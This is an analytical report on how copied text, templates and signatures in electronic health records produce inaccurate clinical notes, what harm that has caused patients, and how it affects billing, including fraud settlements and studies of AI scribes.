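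In real records, a note may also be copied into more than one later note. On Wednesday, a resident may carry Tuesday's progress note forward, and a consultant may copy from it too. If every note supplies text to two later ones, each wrong note leads on average to 2 × (1 − *q*) new wrong notes, so the number of wrong notes grows whenever *q* is below 50%. Correcting the error in one branch doesn't correct it in the others.

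## Do templates and signatures record work that was not done?

Clinical notes sometimes record questions and examinations that never took place, and templates and signatures both make this easy. Observers who followed emergency physicians at two teaching hospitals could confirm about half of the body systems that the physicians recorded examining and fewer than two in five of those they recorded asking about. A template can insert a finding that nobody observed, whereas copied text usually starts as somebody's observation, even if it later goes out of date.

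### How a default becomes a finding

If a form opens with a complete normal examination already filled in, a clinician who doesn't look in the patient's ears still records "ears normal" unless someone deletes the words. A blank form would instead have a gap that a reader could see.

The same applies to the review of systems, a set of questions about symptoms organized by body system (heart, lungs, skin and so on). Clinicians often finish it with a stock sentence such as "all other systems negative", which implies that they asked about every remaining system and the patient reported no problems.

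A default finding often describes the patient correctly but records an examination the physician didn't do. Most people's ears are normal, so "ears normal" will usually be true even when nobody looked, and a reader can't tell that nobody did. Reviewers mostly notice the absurd cases, such as the physical examinations that AI scribes have recorded for telephone calls. ICD10monitor's *False and Nonsensical Medical Records Reportedly Not Unusual*, a trade press article, mentions patients "re-growing limbs" and a head examination that included bowel sounds.

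Defaults are more dangerous when the patient's condition is abnormal or changing. In a case on PSNet, a man was hospitalized after a motorcycle crash. His progress notes from day 5 to day 10 contained identical examinations, each filled in from an earlier note, that included the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9 a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs. In the commentary, MacDonald advises authors to insert small blocks of text, such as a normal lung examination, instead of pasting complete examinations. The author has to choose to insert each block, although it can still be false.

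### Comparing notes with what happened

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared physicians' notes with direct observation. Between 2016 and 2018, trained observers followed emergency medicine residents and marked each examination step on a checklist while recorders in the room captured the conversation. The residents believed they were in a time-and-motion study. Twelve took part, but three withdrew their data after learning the real purpose, leaving nine residents and 180 patient visits.

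The median note documented a review of 14 body systems, while the median recording covered five. The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%. Much of the gap came from the stock sentence about all other systems, which appeared in 97 of the 177 notes in this analysis. The researchers counted that sentence as documenting all 14 systems. When they counted only the systems that residents had listed individually, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. Residents covered a median of five systems in visits where they used the sentence and four in visits where they did not, so its use reflected almost no difference in questioning.

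For the physical examination, the researchers counted only statements that implied a visible act. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted because it implies listening with a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not. About 16% of the documented body systems contained nothing an observer could have checked. Of the remaining 1,429, observation confirmed 760 (53.2%). The scoring favored the residents, since one relevant step was enough to confirm an entire system.

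The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of body parts unrelated to the patient's complaint.

| Reason for visit | Unconfirmed ear, nose and throat examinations | Unconfirmed heart and lung examinations | Unconfirmed abdominal or genitourinary examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
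| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Patients with abdominal pain nearly always received the abdominal examination recorded in the note, but usually not the recorded ear, nose and throat examination. One would expect this if residents examined what mattered and ready-made text supplied the rest. Residents had some reason to leave that text in, because payment rules rewarded long examinations. Berdahl and colleagues could not measure template use, so their study does not show how much of the gap between notes and observed examinations was due to templates. Human scribes made little difference. Observation confirmed 53.6% of the body systems recorded as examined in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one.

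Some of the unconfirmed work may have taken place. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who could have missed a step that only a physician would notice, and they sometimes missed a resident's return to the bedside. They did not follow the supervisor, who could edit the note and may have added findings from a separate examination. Nine residents from one training program also cannot represent emergency physicians in general.

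In *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020), actors posing as patients arrived unannounced at the offices of 36 physicians and secretly recorded 105 visits. Compared with the recordings, the physicians' notes included 181 findings that the physicians had not elicited and left out 455 that they had. That is an average of 1.7 false entries and 4.3 missing ones per note, and 90% of the notes had at least one error.

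The physicians did not know they were being recorded, so they had no reason to behave unusually well. But the actors played only four cases, and an audio recording can miss an examination done in silence. The counts also cannot be compared with the emergency department percentages, because 181 is the number of false entries, not a share of everything the physicians wrote.

Real patients also sometimes report that their notes record work that was not done. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three health systems that let them read their notes. Of the 22,889 who had read them, 21% had found what they thought was a mistake. Among the 356 classifiable mistakes that patients considered very serious, 24 involved the physical examination, including examinations that patients said never happened. Another 24 involved conversations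 or other events that patients said had not taken place, such as a discussion of an injection's risks. Patients can misremember, and only 22% of those invited replied, so the survey doesn't show how common such entries are.

Physicians have also admitted to recording work they had not done. PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011) summarizes a 2008 survey by Sharma, Kostis and colleagues in which more than half reported questionable practices. These included recording information they had not obtained themselves and writing notes on patients they had not seen or examined. Because the figure combines these practices, it cannot be used to determine how many physicians wrote such notes.

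### What a supervisor's signature certifies

A teaching physician who bills Medicare must be present for the key portion of a service and take part in managing the patient. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the key portion depends on the service. In an ordinary visit, it is the portion that determines the level billed. In surgery, it is every critical portion, but not the opening and closing, and in an endoscopy, it is the entire viewing.

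CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), a revision of the Medicare claims manual, gave examples of entries that did and did not meet the documentation requirement.

| Supervisor's entry | CMS's view in 2011 | Could someone write it without seeing the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| "Seen and agree." | Unacceptable | Yes |
| "Patient seen and evaluated." | Unacceptable | Yes |
| "I saw the patient with the resident and agree with the resident's findings …" | Acceptable | Yes |
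| "Agree with resident's note but lower extremities are weaker, now 3/5" | Acceptable | Only by guessing or by using someone else's measurement |

CMS rejected the short phrases because a reader cannot tell from them whether the supervising physician was present, evaluated the patient or had any part in the plan. In the longer stock phrase, the physician states that they saw the patient, and an auditor can hold them to that specific claim. But because the physician may use prewritten text, the phrase meets the requirement without providing independent evidence that they saw the patient.

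The rules have since reduced how much a supervisor has to write. In 2011, a resident's statement that the supervisor was present did not count. CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) lets other members of the team write that statement if the supervisor signs and dates it. When a medical student examines a patient, the teaching physician must still perform or repeat the examination personally. But according to the AMA's *Are physicians required to redocument non-physician entries in the patient record?*, the physician can verify the student's written account with only a signature and a date. This saves physicians from rewriting the account, but the signature may then be the only record of the physician's own examination.

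Some institutions require more than a signed template. UBMD, a physicians' group in Buffalo, New York, supplies a ready-made attestation in a 2025 compliance guide but requires the physician to add a detail specific to that patient's visit. It does not accept an electronic signature alone.

### Do supervisors read what they sign?

The evidence on this is thin and mostly indirect. A resident and an attending physician had both signed every note that Berdahl and colleagues analyzed, yet the notes still contained 669 unconfirmed examination entries. The researchers did not compare drafts with final notes, so the attending physicians may have removed some false entries before signing.

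Event logs could provide a better answer. MacDonald cites a study by Hripcsak and colleagues that used them to see who opened nurses' notes. Attending physicians and residents viewed fewer than 20% of the notes, and about 16% had no reader other than the author. A similar study of co-signed notes could measure how long each supervisor kept the note open and what they changed, although a physician can open a note without reading it.

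Supervisors write short notes, largely from templates. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, the median attending note was 1,922 characters, less than a fifth the length of a resident's. Templates supplied 57% of the text, and attendings typed or dictated 26%. A careful supervisor may need to add only a short note, so these figures don't show whether supervisors read the residents' work.

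Even a supervisor who reads the note may not make it more accurate. PSNet's *Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes* reports that in the Michigan comparison of paper and electronic notes, trainees made fewer documentation errors than attending physicians in both formats.

Victoroff (2012), in *Electronic health records*, satirizes what different people think an electronic signature means. The plaintiff's attorney in the essay takes it as a guarantee of every word and punctuation mark, while the resident considers it "purely ceremonial" and sees no reason to read the text before signing. The essay is a deliberately exaggerated opinion piece, but Victoroff also points out that login data already identifies who handled an entry. If so, a signature adds information about the content only when the signer has checked it.

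### The case for templates

Missing entries are also common and can mislead too. The physicians in the study by Weiner and colleagues left out two and a half times as many findings as they invented. A systematic review, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, covers earlier comparisons of records with actual visits. In one, the records mentioned only 31% of the smoking advice and 29% of the alcohol counseling that clinicians had given, which made counseling look much rarer than it was.

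Missing findings were also the main weakness of the paper notes in the Michigan comparison. According to Fierce Healthcare, the comparison used five conditions with physical signs that do not change, including a leg amputation and a permanently irregular heartbeat, so the researchers could tell that a finding was missing or wrong without having watched the examination. A physician reading one of the paper notes might not have learned about the amputation.

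Templates can also prompt staff to record details they would otherwise leave out. *Adherence to Evidence‐Based Guidelines and Implications When Designing Electronic Documentation* compares urinary catheter records at two hospitals, one with an electronic template and one without. Staff recorded the volume of fluid in the balloon that holds the catheter in place for 36% of patients with the template and 7% without it. They named the person who inserted the catheter in 44% of cases with the template and 12% without it. Most of the records were incomplete even with the template, which suggests that its fields started out blank and staff had to enter the details themselves.

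These results show that records were fuller, but not that care was more complete. A template can remind a clinician to perform a step only if the clinician sees it before the patient leaves. After that, it can only prompt the clinician to recall doing the step or to record it without having done it.

### Cheap and costly statements

The more often a statement appears when someone did the work than when nobody did, the stronger the evidence it gives that the work was done. A statement that is hard to produce without doing the work is usually better evidence than one its author could produce just as easily if it were false.

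The figures on smoking advice show the difference. In that comparison, the record contained an entry in 31% of the visits where the clinician gave advice and in only 1% of those where the clinician did not. If clinicians gave advice in half of all visits, a reader could draw these conclusions.

| How the entry gets into the record | Chance that advice was given if the entry is present | Chance that advice was given if it is missing |
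|---|---|---|
| The clinician adds it (31% of visits with advice, 1% without) | 97% | 41% |
| A template adds it to every note | 50% | No notes without it |

The clinician's entry is strong evidence that the action was done, although a missing entry proves little. The template removes every omission, but its entry leaves the probability that the action was done at 50%, where it started. Some real entries are almost as uninformative. In another study in the same review, the record contained an entry for one action in 91% of the cases where that action had not occurred.

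*Evaluating the Correct Documentation of Physician Details and Time*, a British audit of 83 surgical ward notes, found that every note had a date, because staff printed the sheets with the date already on them each morning. Only 27.7% had the time of the entry, which someone had to write in. The printed dates were probably correct, but they were not evidence that the clinician had checked them.

Specific measurements usually take more work to produce. The "3/5" in the CMS example is a grade of muscle strength on a scale where 5 is normal, and a physician would ordinarily have to test the patient's legs to obtain it. Inventing the grade is also risky, because a colleague can repeat the test and get a different result. "Agree with resident's findings" is much less risky to write because it contains no new finding to check.

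Some numbers take little effort to record, though. A breathing rate of 16 is a safe guess for most adults, and a device can send a measurement to the chart without anyone looking at it. A resident can also copy "3/5" into the next day's note, where it looks like a new measurement even though no one had to repeat the test.

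## Has copied text harmed patients?

Copied text has contributed to serious harm in individual cases, including a fatal heart attack and a late diagnosis of meningitis in an infant. How often this happens is unknown. The closest figure to a rate is that copying mistakes contributed to about five of 190 diagnostic errors in primary care. It is much easier to find an error in a note than to prove that the error changed a patient's treatment. Grattan and colleagues counted about three errors per intensive care note but did not look for harm.

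### Where 2.6% and 35% come from

Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013), in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, studied visits from October 2006 to September 2007 at a Veterans Affairs facility and a private health system. A computer search flagged patients who had an unplanned hospital stay or another visit within 14 days, since a quick return can mean the first clinician missed something. Physicians read 1,343 of these records, plus 614 from visits the search had not flagged. They counted a diagnostic error only if the information available at the first visit should have led the clinician to the right diagnosis or to further tests.

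They found 190 errors. In 7.4% of these cases, the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit, and in 35.7% of that smaller group, copying mistakes contributed to the error. The percentages imply these numbers:

| Group | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where the clinician had copied earlier notes | 7.4% of 190 | 14 cases |
| Errors to which a copying mistake contributed | 35.7% of 14 | 5 cases |
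| Share of all diagnostic errors | 5 ÷ 190 | 2.6% |

Experts attributed 2.6% of the 190 errors to copying mistakes, according to *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, a systematic review by Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017). Dean wrongly put the share at more than 35%, which would be about 68 cases. The 35.7% applies only to the 14 cases with copied notes.

The correct figure is imprecise because it rests on only five cases among 190 errors. If those errors were a simple random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The data predate much of the growth in copying, so the share could be higher now.

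Tsou and colleagues call the result a causative link, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Only one reviewer judged what had contributed to each error. A second reviewer checked a tenth of the records to see where the diagnostic process had broken down, and the two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The study also did not report how often clinicians copied notes at visits without an error. If they copied just as often at those visits, copying may not have raised the risk of error. In a sample of 239 outpatient notes that Tsou and colleagues cite, 10.8% contained copied material, so 7.4% is not obviously high. But those notes came from other clinics, and the researchers who examined them did not define copying.

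Other problems were far more common among the 190 errors. Reviewers found faults in ordering tests in 57.4% of cases, in taking the patient's history in 56.3%, and in the physical examination in 47.4%. They judged that most of the errors could cause considerable harm or worse, but Singh and colleagues did not describe the five copying mistakes or say what happened to those patients.

### What happened in individual cases

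The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes a fatal heart attack in the 2021 update to its safety notice *Preventing copy-and-paste errors in EHRs* (2015). An emergency department had discharged a man with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and possible heart disease, and told him to see his primary care physician for a stress test, which checks how the heart copes with exertion. Over the next two years, the physician copied the same Assessment and Plan into the notes for 12 office visits and never diagnosed the heart disease. The physician was liable for the man's death.

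The notice describes the physician as "updating" the plan, but the sentence is probably missing the word "without". Neither the notice nor its source for the case, a review by Tsou and colleagues, explains why the physician failed to make the diagnosis. Copying the plan may have kept the physician from reconsidering it, or the physician may have already dismissed heart disease and had no reason to write anything new. Legal liability for the death does not show which explanation is correct.

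The link between a copied sentence and a missed decision is easier to trace in the infant's case, which is also in the review by Tsou and colleagues. The infant had a fever and a rash and was unusually fussy.

| Step | Reported or inferred |
|---|---|
| The first note records no exposure to tuberculosis, although the infant had recently traveled to a country where the disease is common | Reported |
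| Notes from later visits repeat the entry by copy-paste for two weeks | Reported |
| Clinicians take exposure as ruled out, so they do not ask about travel or test for tuberculosis | Inferred |
| An emergency department diagnoses tuberculous meningitis, and the child survives with significant lasting deficits | Reported |

Copying may have done harm by letting clinicians write up each visit without asking about exposure again, when a parent could have mentioned the trip. This is an inference, however. Copying did not create the false entry, and a clinician who typed every note might also have failed to ask.

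The same uncertainty applies to the woman who never received her planned heparin, because the order was already missing before any text was copied. Hersh points out that clinicians using paper records can also write a plan and fail to order it, and had never seen a count of how often this happens.

Some copying errors harm patients or families without affecting treatment. Tsou and colleagues describe a comatose patient whose notes read "postoperative day 2" for five and a half weeks. A physician who relied on the notes told the family that the patient had just had surgery, and never regained their trust. In another case, someone copied a family history of cancer into a patient's own list of active problems, and insurers accused the patient of withholding information.

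### Twelve safety reports

The review was part of the work of the Partnership for Health IT Patient Safety, a group of clinicians, software vendors and safety experts convened by ECRI. The group also analyzed 12 reports that health care providers submitted to ECRI between 2013 and 2015. None described a serious event. Four concerned orders or labels, four clinical notes, three test results, and one a message to a patient that contained text from someone else's chart.

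Several of the reports describe errors that could have caused harm if nobody had noticed them. A nurse who routinely copied details from one order to the next labeled both samples from a two-sided biopsy "left". Someone pasted a report of severe blood vessel disease into the wrong patient's chart, where the wrong age and unexpectedly bad result revealed the error. In the most worrying report, a consultant combined inaccurate text from the primary team's notes with new information, which changed the patient's diagnosis and management.

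Copying did not cause every reported error. In one report, a pharmacist printed an incorrect label for an intravenous drug after forgetting to paste in the new instructions. In another, someone ordered an X-ray in the wrong chart, and staff used copy-paste to move the X-ray report into the right record.

Twelve voluntary reports cannot show how often such events happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported. ECRI also collected root-cause analyses, which are formal investigations of why something went wrong, but none mentioned copying.

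### Comparing patients with more and less copied text

Besides the study by Singh and colleagues, Tsou and colleagues found only one study that linked copying to patients' outcomes. In it, Turchin and colleagues examined notes on lifestyle counseling for people with diabetes, and treated a counseling statement as copied if it was identical to one in the same clinician's previous note. Each additional monthly counseling session recorded in new words was associated with a 4.35-fold higher rate of reaching the target for long-term blood sugar. Copied statements made no more difference than no statement.

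The most likely explanation is that many copied statements recorded counseling that was brief or never took place. If so, the patients were worse off because they missed the counseling, and the copied text was only a sign that they had. Clinicians who write new text each time may also be more attentive in other ways, or may write it for patients who are already trying to change their habits.

One study measured how much clinicians copied in the notes of 50 adults with hospital-acquired conditions, such as infections and pressure sores that develop during a stay, at a large academic medical center between 2017 and 2021. It had no comparison group of patients without such conditions, so it cannot show whether copying raises the risk of developing them.

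Even with a comparison group, length of stay could create a misleading association between copying and harm. Suppose every patient has a 1% chance of acquiring a condition on each hospital day, and copying has no effect on it. A patient who stays four days has a 3.9% risk, and one who stays 20 days has an 18.2% risk. If longer stays also produce more copied text, patients with heavily copied notes will appear to have more than four times the risk of the others. Harm can also lead to more copying, since a new infection prolongs the stay and gives clinicians more notes to copy.

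Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing similarly ill patients on the same day of their stay and by measuring only the copying done before the condition appeared. All 50 patients had stayed more than three days, but that requirement would not remove the difference between a four-day stay and a 20-day one.

### What malpractice claims show

Lawyers and expert reviewers examine what went wrong in malpractice claims, and insurers classify the causes. Health Data Management's *Health IT mistakes can hurt patient safety* reports on a 2019 study by Graber and colleagues, who used a national claims database maintained by CRICO, a group of insurance and risk management companies owned by the Harvard medical community. They found 248 cases in which electronic records had contributed to the problem, less than 1% of the database. More than 80% of the cases involved moderate or severe harm,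 according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *EHR Vulnerabilities Lead to Severe Harm, Death for Patients*.

CRICO later analyzed cases closed between 2017 and 2021. Record systems again played a part in about 1% of them, and roughly a third of those involved copied or pre-populated text, or about three in every 1,000 cases. The share due to copying alone must be smaller, because this figure includes pre-populated text, which comes from templates.

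The pattern is similar in diagnostic claims. Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, started with 238 outpatient claims that CRICO's reviewers had linked to both a diagnosis and the record system. Two physicians read a summary of each claim. They confirmed that 199 concerned a diagnostic error and judged that the record system might have contributed to 122. Of those 122, eight (6.6%) involved a documentation error, 56 an ordering error and 56 an error in interpreting data.

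Krevat and colleagues did not count copied text separately. Some of the eight errors may not have involved copying, and a case in which an old copied finding misled a clinician might have been counted under data interpretation instead. For 33 claims, the physicians could not tell from the summaries whether the record system had played any part.

All three analyses drew on CRICO's claims, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate insurers would be. The Doctors Company, another insurer, also attributed about 1% of its claims to record systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR-related medical malpractice claims tripled since 2010, study finds* reports that the company closed 216 such claims from 2010 to 2018, and that the annual number rose from seven to an average of 22.5 in the last two years. Hospitals and clinics were adopting electronic records over the same period,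 so the increase does not show that the records became more dangerous.

Malpractice claims involve severe harm far more often than medical errors in general do. According to a commentary published with the paper by Singh and colleagues, only about 1% of injuries from negligence lead to a claim, usually when the patient has died or is permanently disabled. Lawsuits are expensive, so suing over a minor injury is rarely worth the cost. Suppose that of 1,000 negligent injuries, 100 are severe and lead to eight claims, while the other 900 are minor and lead to two. Severe injuries are then 10% of the injuries but 80% of the claims. The high rate of severe harm in the CRICO cases is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a typical record error is.

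Errors that leave clear evidence, such as a tumor visible on an old scan, are also more likely to lead to claims. Copied text can matter in court even if it did not cause the injury. *Plagiarized Passages in ED Chart Cause Legal Problems* describes a patient who lost both legs below the knee and sued over a delayed diagnosis. The emergency physician had pasted in a nurse's summary and text from earlier visits, and the patient's lawyer used the copying to cast doubt on the record and the care. CRICO found that claims involving copied text were more likely than others to end in a payment, although the average payment was about the same. Damaged credibility may help explain why more of these claims were paid.

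### Is the harm small or uncounted?

Some of the low figures probably reflect how investigators look for harm. Singh and colleagues' reviewers worked from the record, so they could recognize a missed diagnosis only if the record contained a clue to it. If a clinician had pasted in a normal examination where an abnormal finding belonged, the reviewers might have seen no missed opportunity. In the heparin case, the notes agreed with one another, and the error appeared only when someone compared them with the medication record. Tsou and colleagues add that providers had only recently begun to recognize and report copying as a factor in safety events.

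Lawsuits are less open to this objection. According to Curi's *Claims Case Study Failure to Follow Appropriate EMR Processes*, an insurer's account of a malpractice case, lawyers on both sides now routinely request the system's audit trail, which can help them trace how an entry got into the record. But these investigations cover only the small share of injuries that lead to a claim.

The opposing view is that if copying often caused serious harm, studies would have found more than a handful of cases, since clinicians copy text into notes every day. Preventing copying could also cause harm, because retyping introduces mistakes and a hurried clinician may leave out a treatment that a copied plan would have included. In a large survey that Tsou and colleagues cite, 25% of physicians agreed that copying made notes more likely to lead to a mistake in care, but 82% wanted it to continue. Supporters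 also say copying saves time, although this is not well established either.

The evidence is consistent with a small average risk and occasional severe consequences, but it does not rule out a much larger risk. Few of the studies were designed to detect harm from copied text, so the small number of cases reflects the limits of the searches more than the safety of copying.

A randomized trial would be the most direct test, but it would have to be very large. Suppose that 2% of hospital patients suffer a serious preventable injury and that copying contributes to 2.6% of those injuries. Eliminating copying would at best lower the rate from 2% to about 1.95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 1.1 million patients in each group.

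A more practical study would start with harmed patients, identified from events such as deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care instead of from notes. Researchers would match each one with an unharmed patient who had the same illness at a similar severity and had spent the same number of days in the hospital. Reviewers who did not know which patients had been harmed would use the record system's provenance data to look for false copied statements that could have affected a key decision. If such statements were much more common before harm, the case that harm is undercounted would be far stronger. If they were equally common in both groups, copying would probably account for little of the harm.

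That comparison would not show whether copying is worth its risks, but a hospital could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without being able to copy plans and examinations. Event logs could be used to measure how long they spend on notes. Reviewers could compare the notes with orders and medication records to see whether clinicians left out more treatments when they wrote each plan from scratch. This trial could be much smaller than the comparison, because documentation time can be measured for every note and omissions are far more common than serious injuries.

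## How does copied and templated text affect billing?

Until 2021, adding text to a note could directly raise the payment for an American office visit, because the rules counted the history and examination items in it. The current rules for office visits don't count these items, but the note is still the main evidence for the bill. High-level billing has recently risen at health systems that use AI scribes. In a study at one of these systems, physicians who adopted a scribe billed about 6% more work than colleagues who did not. Billing data cannot show whether the extra charges come from real work that physicians used to leave out of their notes or from text that nothing in the visit supports.

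### How a note sets the price of a visit

American insurers pay for office visits by level. Codes 99211 to 99215 cover patients the practice already knows, and a parallel series covers new patients. Insurers pay more for higher codes. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* (2026), a study by the health care data company Trilliant Health, treats the top two codes in each series as high intensity. The share of visits billed at those levels is one measure of coding intensity, and the number of diagnoses billed per visit is another.

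Before 2021, the level depended mainly on the history, the physical examination and the complexity of the physician's decisions. For an established patient, two of these three components had to reach the level billed. The 1997 guidelines set these minimums for the two middle levels:

| Part of the note | Level 3 (99213) | Level 4 (99214) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the present illness | 1 | 4 |
| Body systems asked about | 1 | 2 |
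| Past, family or social history | None | 1 item |
| Examination elements | 6 | 12 |
| Decision making | Low complexity | Moderate complexity |

History and examination could therefore qualify a visit for level 4 even when the decision was simple. A physician who saw a patient with a mild cold could copy the history from an earlier note and insert a normal examination with 12 elements. Medicare also required the service to be medically necessary, so the count alone did not justify the higher payment. But an auditor could count items more easily than judge whether the patient had needed them. A physician could also be paid more for a templated examination that nobody had performed.

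Since January 1, 2021, the billing level of an office visit has depended on the complexity of the decision making or on the total time the clinician spends on the visit that day. Physicians still take the history and do the examination the patient needs, but recording more items doesn't raise the level.

This removed one reason for note bloat, but it did not make copying slower or templates shorter, and AI scribes may now be adding to the length. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarizes a study in which scribes modestly reduced the time clinicians spent on documentation, but the notes were longer.

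Text can still affect the level through the decision-making component. If a physician renews a prescription for a patient's stable diabetes and does nothing else, the visit ordinarily qualifies for level 3. If the physician also manages the patient's stable high blood pressure, the visit rises to level 4. The physician must address the second condition, so a diagnosis carried over from an old problem list does not count. But a note that says "blood pressure stable, continue current medication" does not show whether anyone discussed it.

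### The Inspector General's warnings

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) investigates fraud and waste in Medicare and other federal health programs. In its 2013 work plan, the office noted that Medicare's contractors were seeing more records with identical documentation across services, according to the law firm Bricker's summary, *OIG recommends fraud safeguards in hospital EHR technology*. The office was also concerned about "overdocumentation", the insertion of false or irrelevant text to make a higher-level bill appear justified.

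For its 2013 report *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology*, the HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed 864 hospitals that had received federal incentive payments for adopting electronic records. About 95% replied.

| What hospitals reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They had a policy on copy-paste | 24% |
| Their event log recorded how text was entered, such as by typing or copying | 44% |
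| Their event log recorded the original author, date and time of copied text | 49% |
| They could delete the event log | 44% |
| They could switch the event log off | 33% |

Most of the copy-paste policies did little to restrict copying. Of the hospitals with a policy, 61% made the user responsible for confirming that copied text was accurate, and only 21% required the user to cite the source. About half of all hospitals said they could not customize the copy function, for example by disabling it.

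Nearly all the hospitals kept their event logs running, but investigators visited eight hospitals and found that none used the logs to look for fraud. Staff used them to protect privacy, for example by checking whether an employee had opened a celebrity's record. The survey data were self-reported by the hospitals. Only 4% had fully moved their progress notes to electronic form, so the survey describes hospitals before most of them could copy notes on a large scale.

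The companion report, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014), covered the 18 contractors that paid Medicare claims, recovered improper payments or investigated fraud. Only three used event log data in their reviews. Nine said they could identify copied language in electronic records, while 15 said they could identify overdocumentation. The difference arises partly because reviewers usually examine one claim at a time. An overlong note may look suspicious on its own, but a copied note can look normal until someone compares it with the patient's other notes.

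The Inspector General recommended that CMS tell its contractors how to detect fraud in electronic records and direct them to use event logs. CMS agreed to the first recommendation and partly to the second. The Inspector General also asked for guidance on copy-paste, which CMS promised to develop. HHS was slow to act on the hospital report. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR fraud recommendations remain unimplemented, HHS Inspector General says* describes a later list of the Inspector General's top 25 unimplemented recommendations, which still included hospital fraud safeguards.

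Copying is legal, as the AMA points out, but the treating physician is responsible for the note's accuracy and completeness, however the text got there. A copied passage therefore does not by itself make a bill false, but the bill is false if, for example, the passage describes a service the clinician did not provide.

### Two fraud cases

The False Claims Act makes people and companies liable for knowingly submitting false bills to the federal government. In July 2016, MD2U, a Louisville, Kentucky, company that sent clinicians to patients' homes, settled a case in which cloned notes were part of the alleged scheme. The Department of Justice's *Louisville Based MD2U, a Regional Provider of Home-Based Care* describes the government's complaint, which alleged that visits often lasted less than ten minutes, and one lasted 34 seconds. MD2U allegedly billed them at the highest level, which typically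 involves an hour with the patient or family.

According to the complaint, the company's software let clinicians paste in notes from visits weeks, months or years earlier, which made it look as though they had done a significant amount of work. If a note still didn't support the highest billing level, the company told the clinician to change it after the visit. The visits were too short for anyone to have done all the recorded work, which made the copied text incriminating.

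MD2U and its owners admitted that they had violated the Act and were liable for about $21.5 million. They could satisfy the judgment by paying $3.3 million and a percentage of the company's net income over five years. The Act allows triple damages plus penalties, so the $21.5 million doesn't measure how much MD2U earned from copying. The government also alleged that MD2U made unnecessary visits and falsely described patients as unable to leave home, including one who went horseback riding.

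A more recent case involved text that software allegedly generated. Vohra Wound Physicians treats wounds in nursing homes, where its clinicians remove dead tissue either surgically or by simpler methods. The Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M* describes the government's allegation that Vohra programmed its record and billing software to charge Medicare for the surgical procedure whichever one the physician performed, and to create false documentation to match. Vohra and its owner settled in November 2025 with no finding of liability. If the allegation was true, an auditor who compared the bills with the notes would have found that they matched, because the same system produced both.

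### What happened to billing after AI scribes arrived

An AI scribe can raise a practice's income in three ways, according to Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm. It can document complex work that the physician would have left out of the note, suggest billing codes the physician would not have thought of, and free up time for more visits, which is the only one of the three that necessarily involves more care for patients.

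Trilliant Health examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. High-intensity billing rose at all six between 2018 and 2024.

| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
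| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

Trilliant Health summarizes the rise as about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. These are large changes, but the study had no comparison group of systems without scribes. Its study period also includes the 2021 rule change and several years before most physicians had access to a scribe. An earlier Trilliant Health analysis also found a rise in physician offices generally, where the share of visits billed as 99214 grew from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

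The rule change cannot easily explain the whole increase. The new rules were already in force between 2021 and 2024, yet the high-intensity share of established-patient visits rose for every category of diagnosis at the six systems. The share rose from 63.1% to 72.6% for mental and behavioral disorders, but only from 33.1% to 35.0% for ear disease. However, physicians may have taken several years to adjust to the new rules, and the pandemic changed which patients came in. The study gives good evidence that billing rose at systems with scribes, but these other possible explanations make it poor evidence that scribes caused the rise.

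The study at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) has a stronger design. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe, from January 2023 to April 2025. They compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among other physicians over the same weeks. The whole period falls after the rule change, and the two groups' billing had moved in parallel before adoption.

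The researchers measured billed work in relative value units, the scale Medicare uses to set fees. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week (5.8%, according to UCSF), worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. They also had 0.80 more visits a week (2.8%) and billed 0.04 more units per visit.

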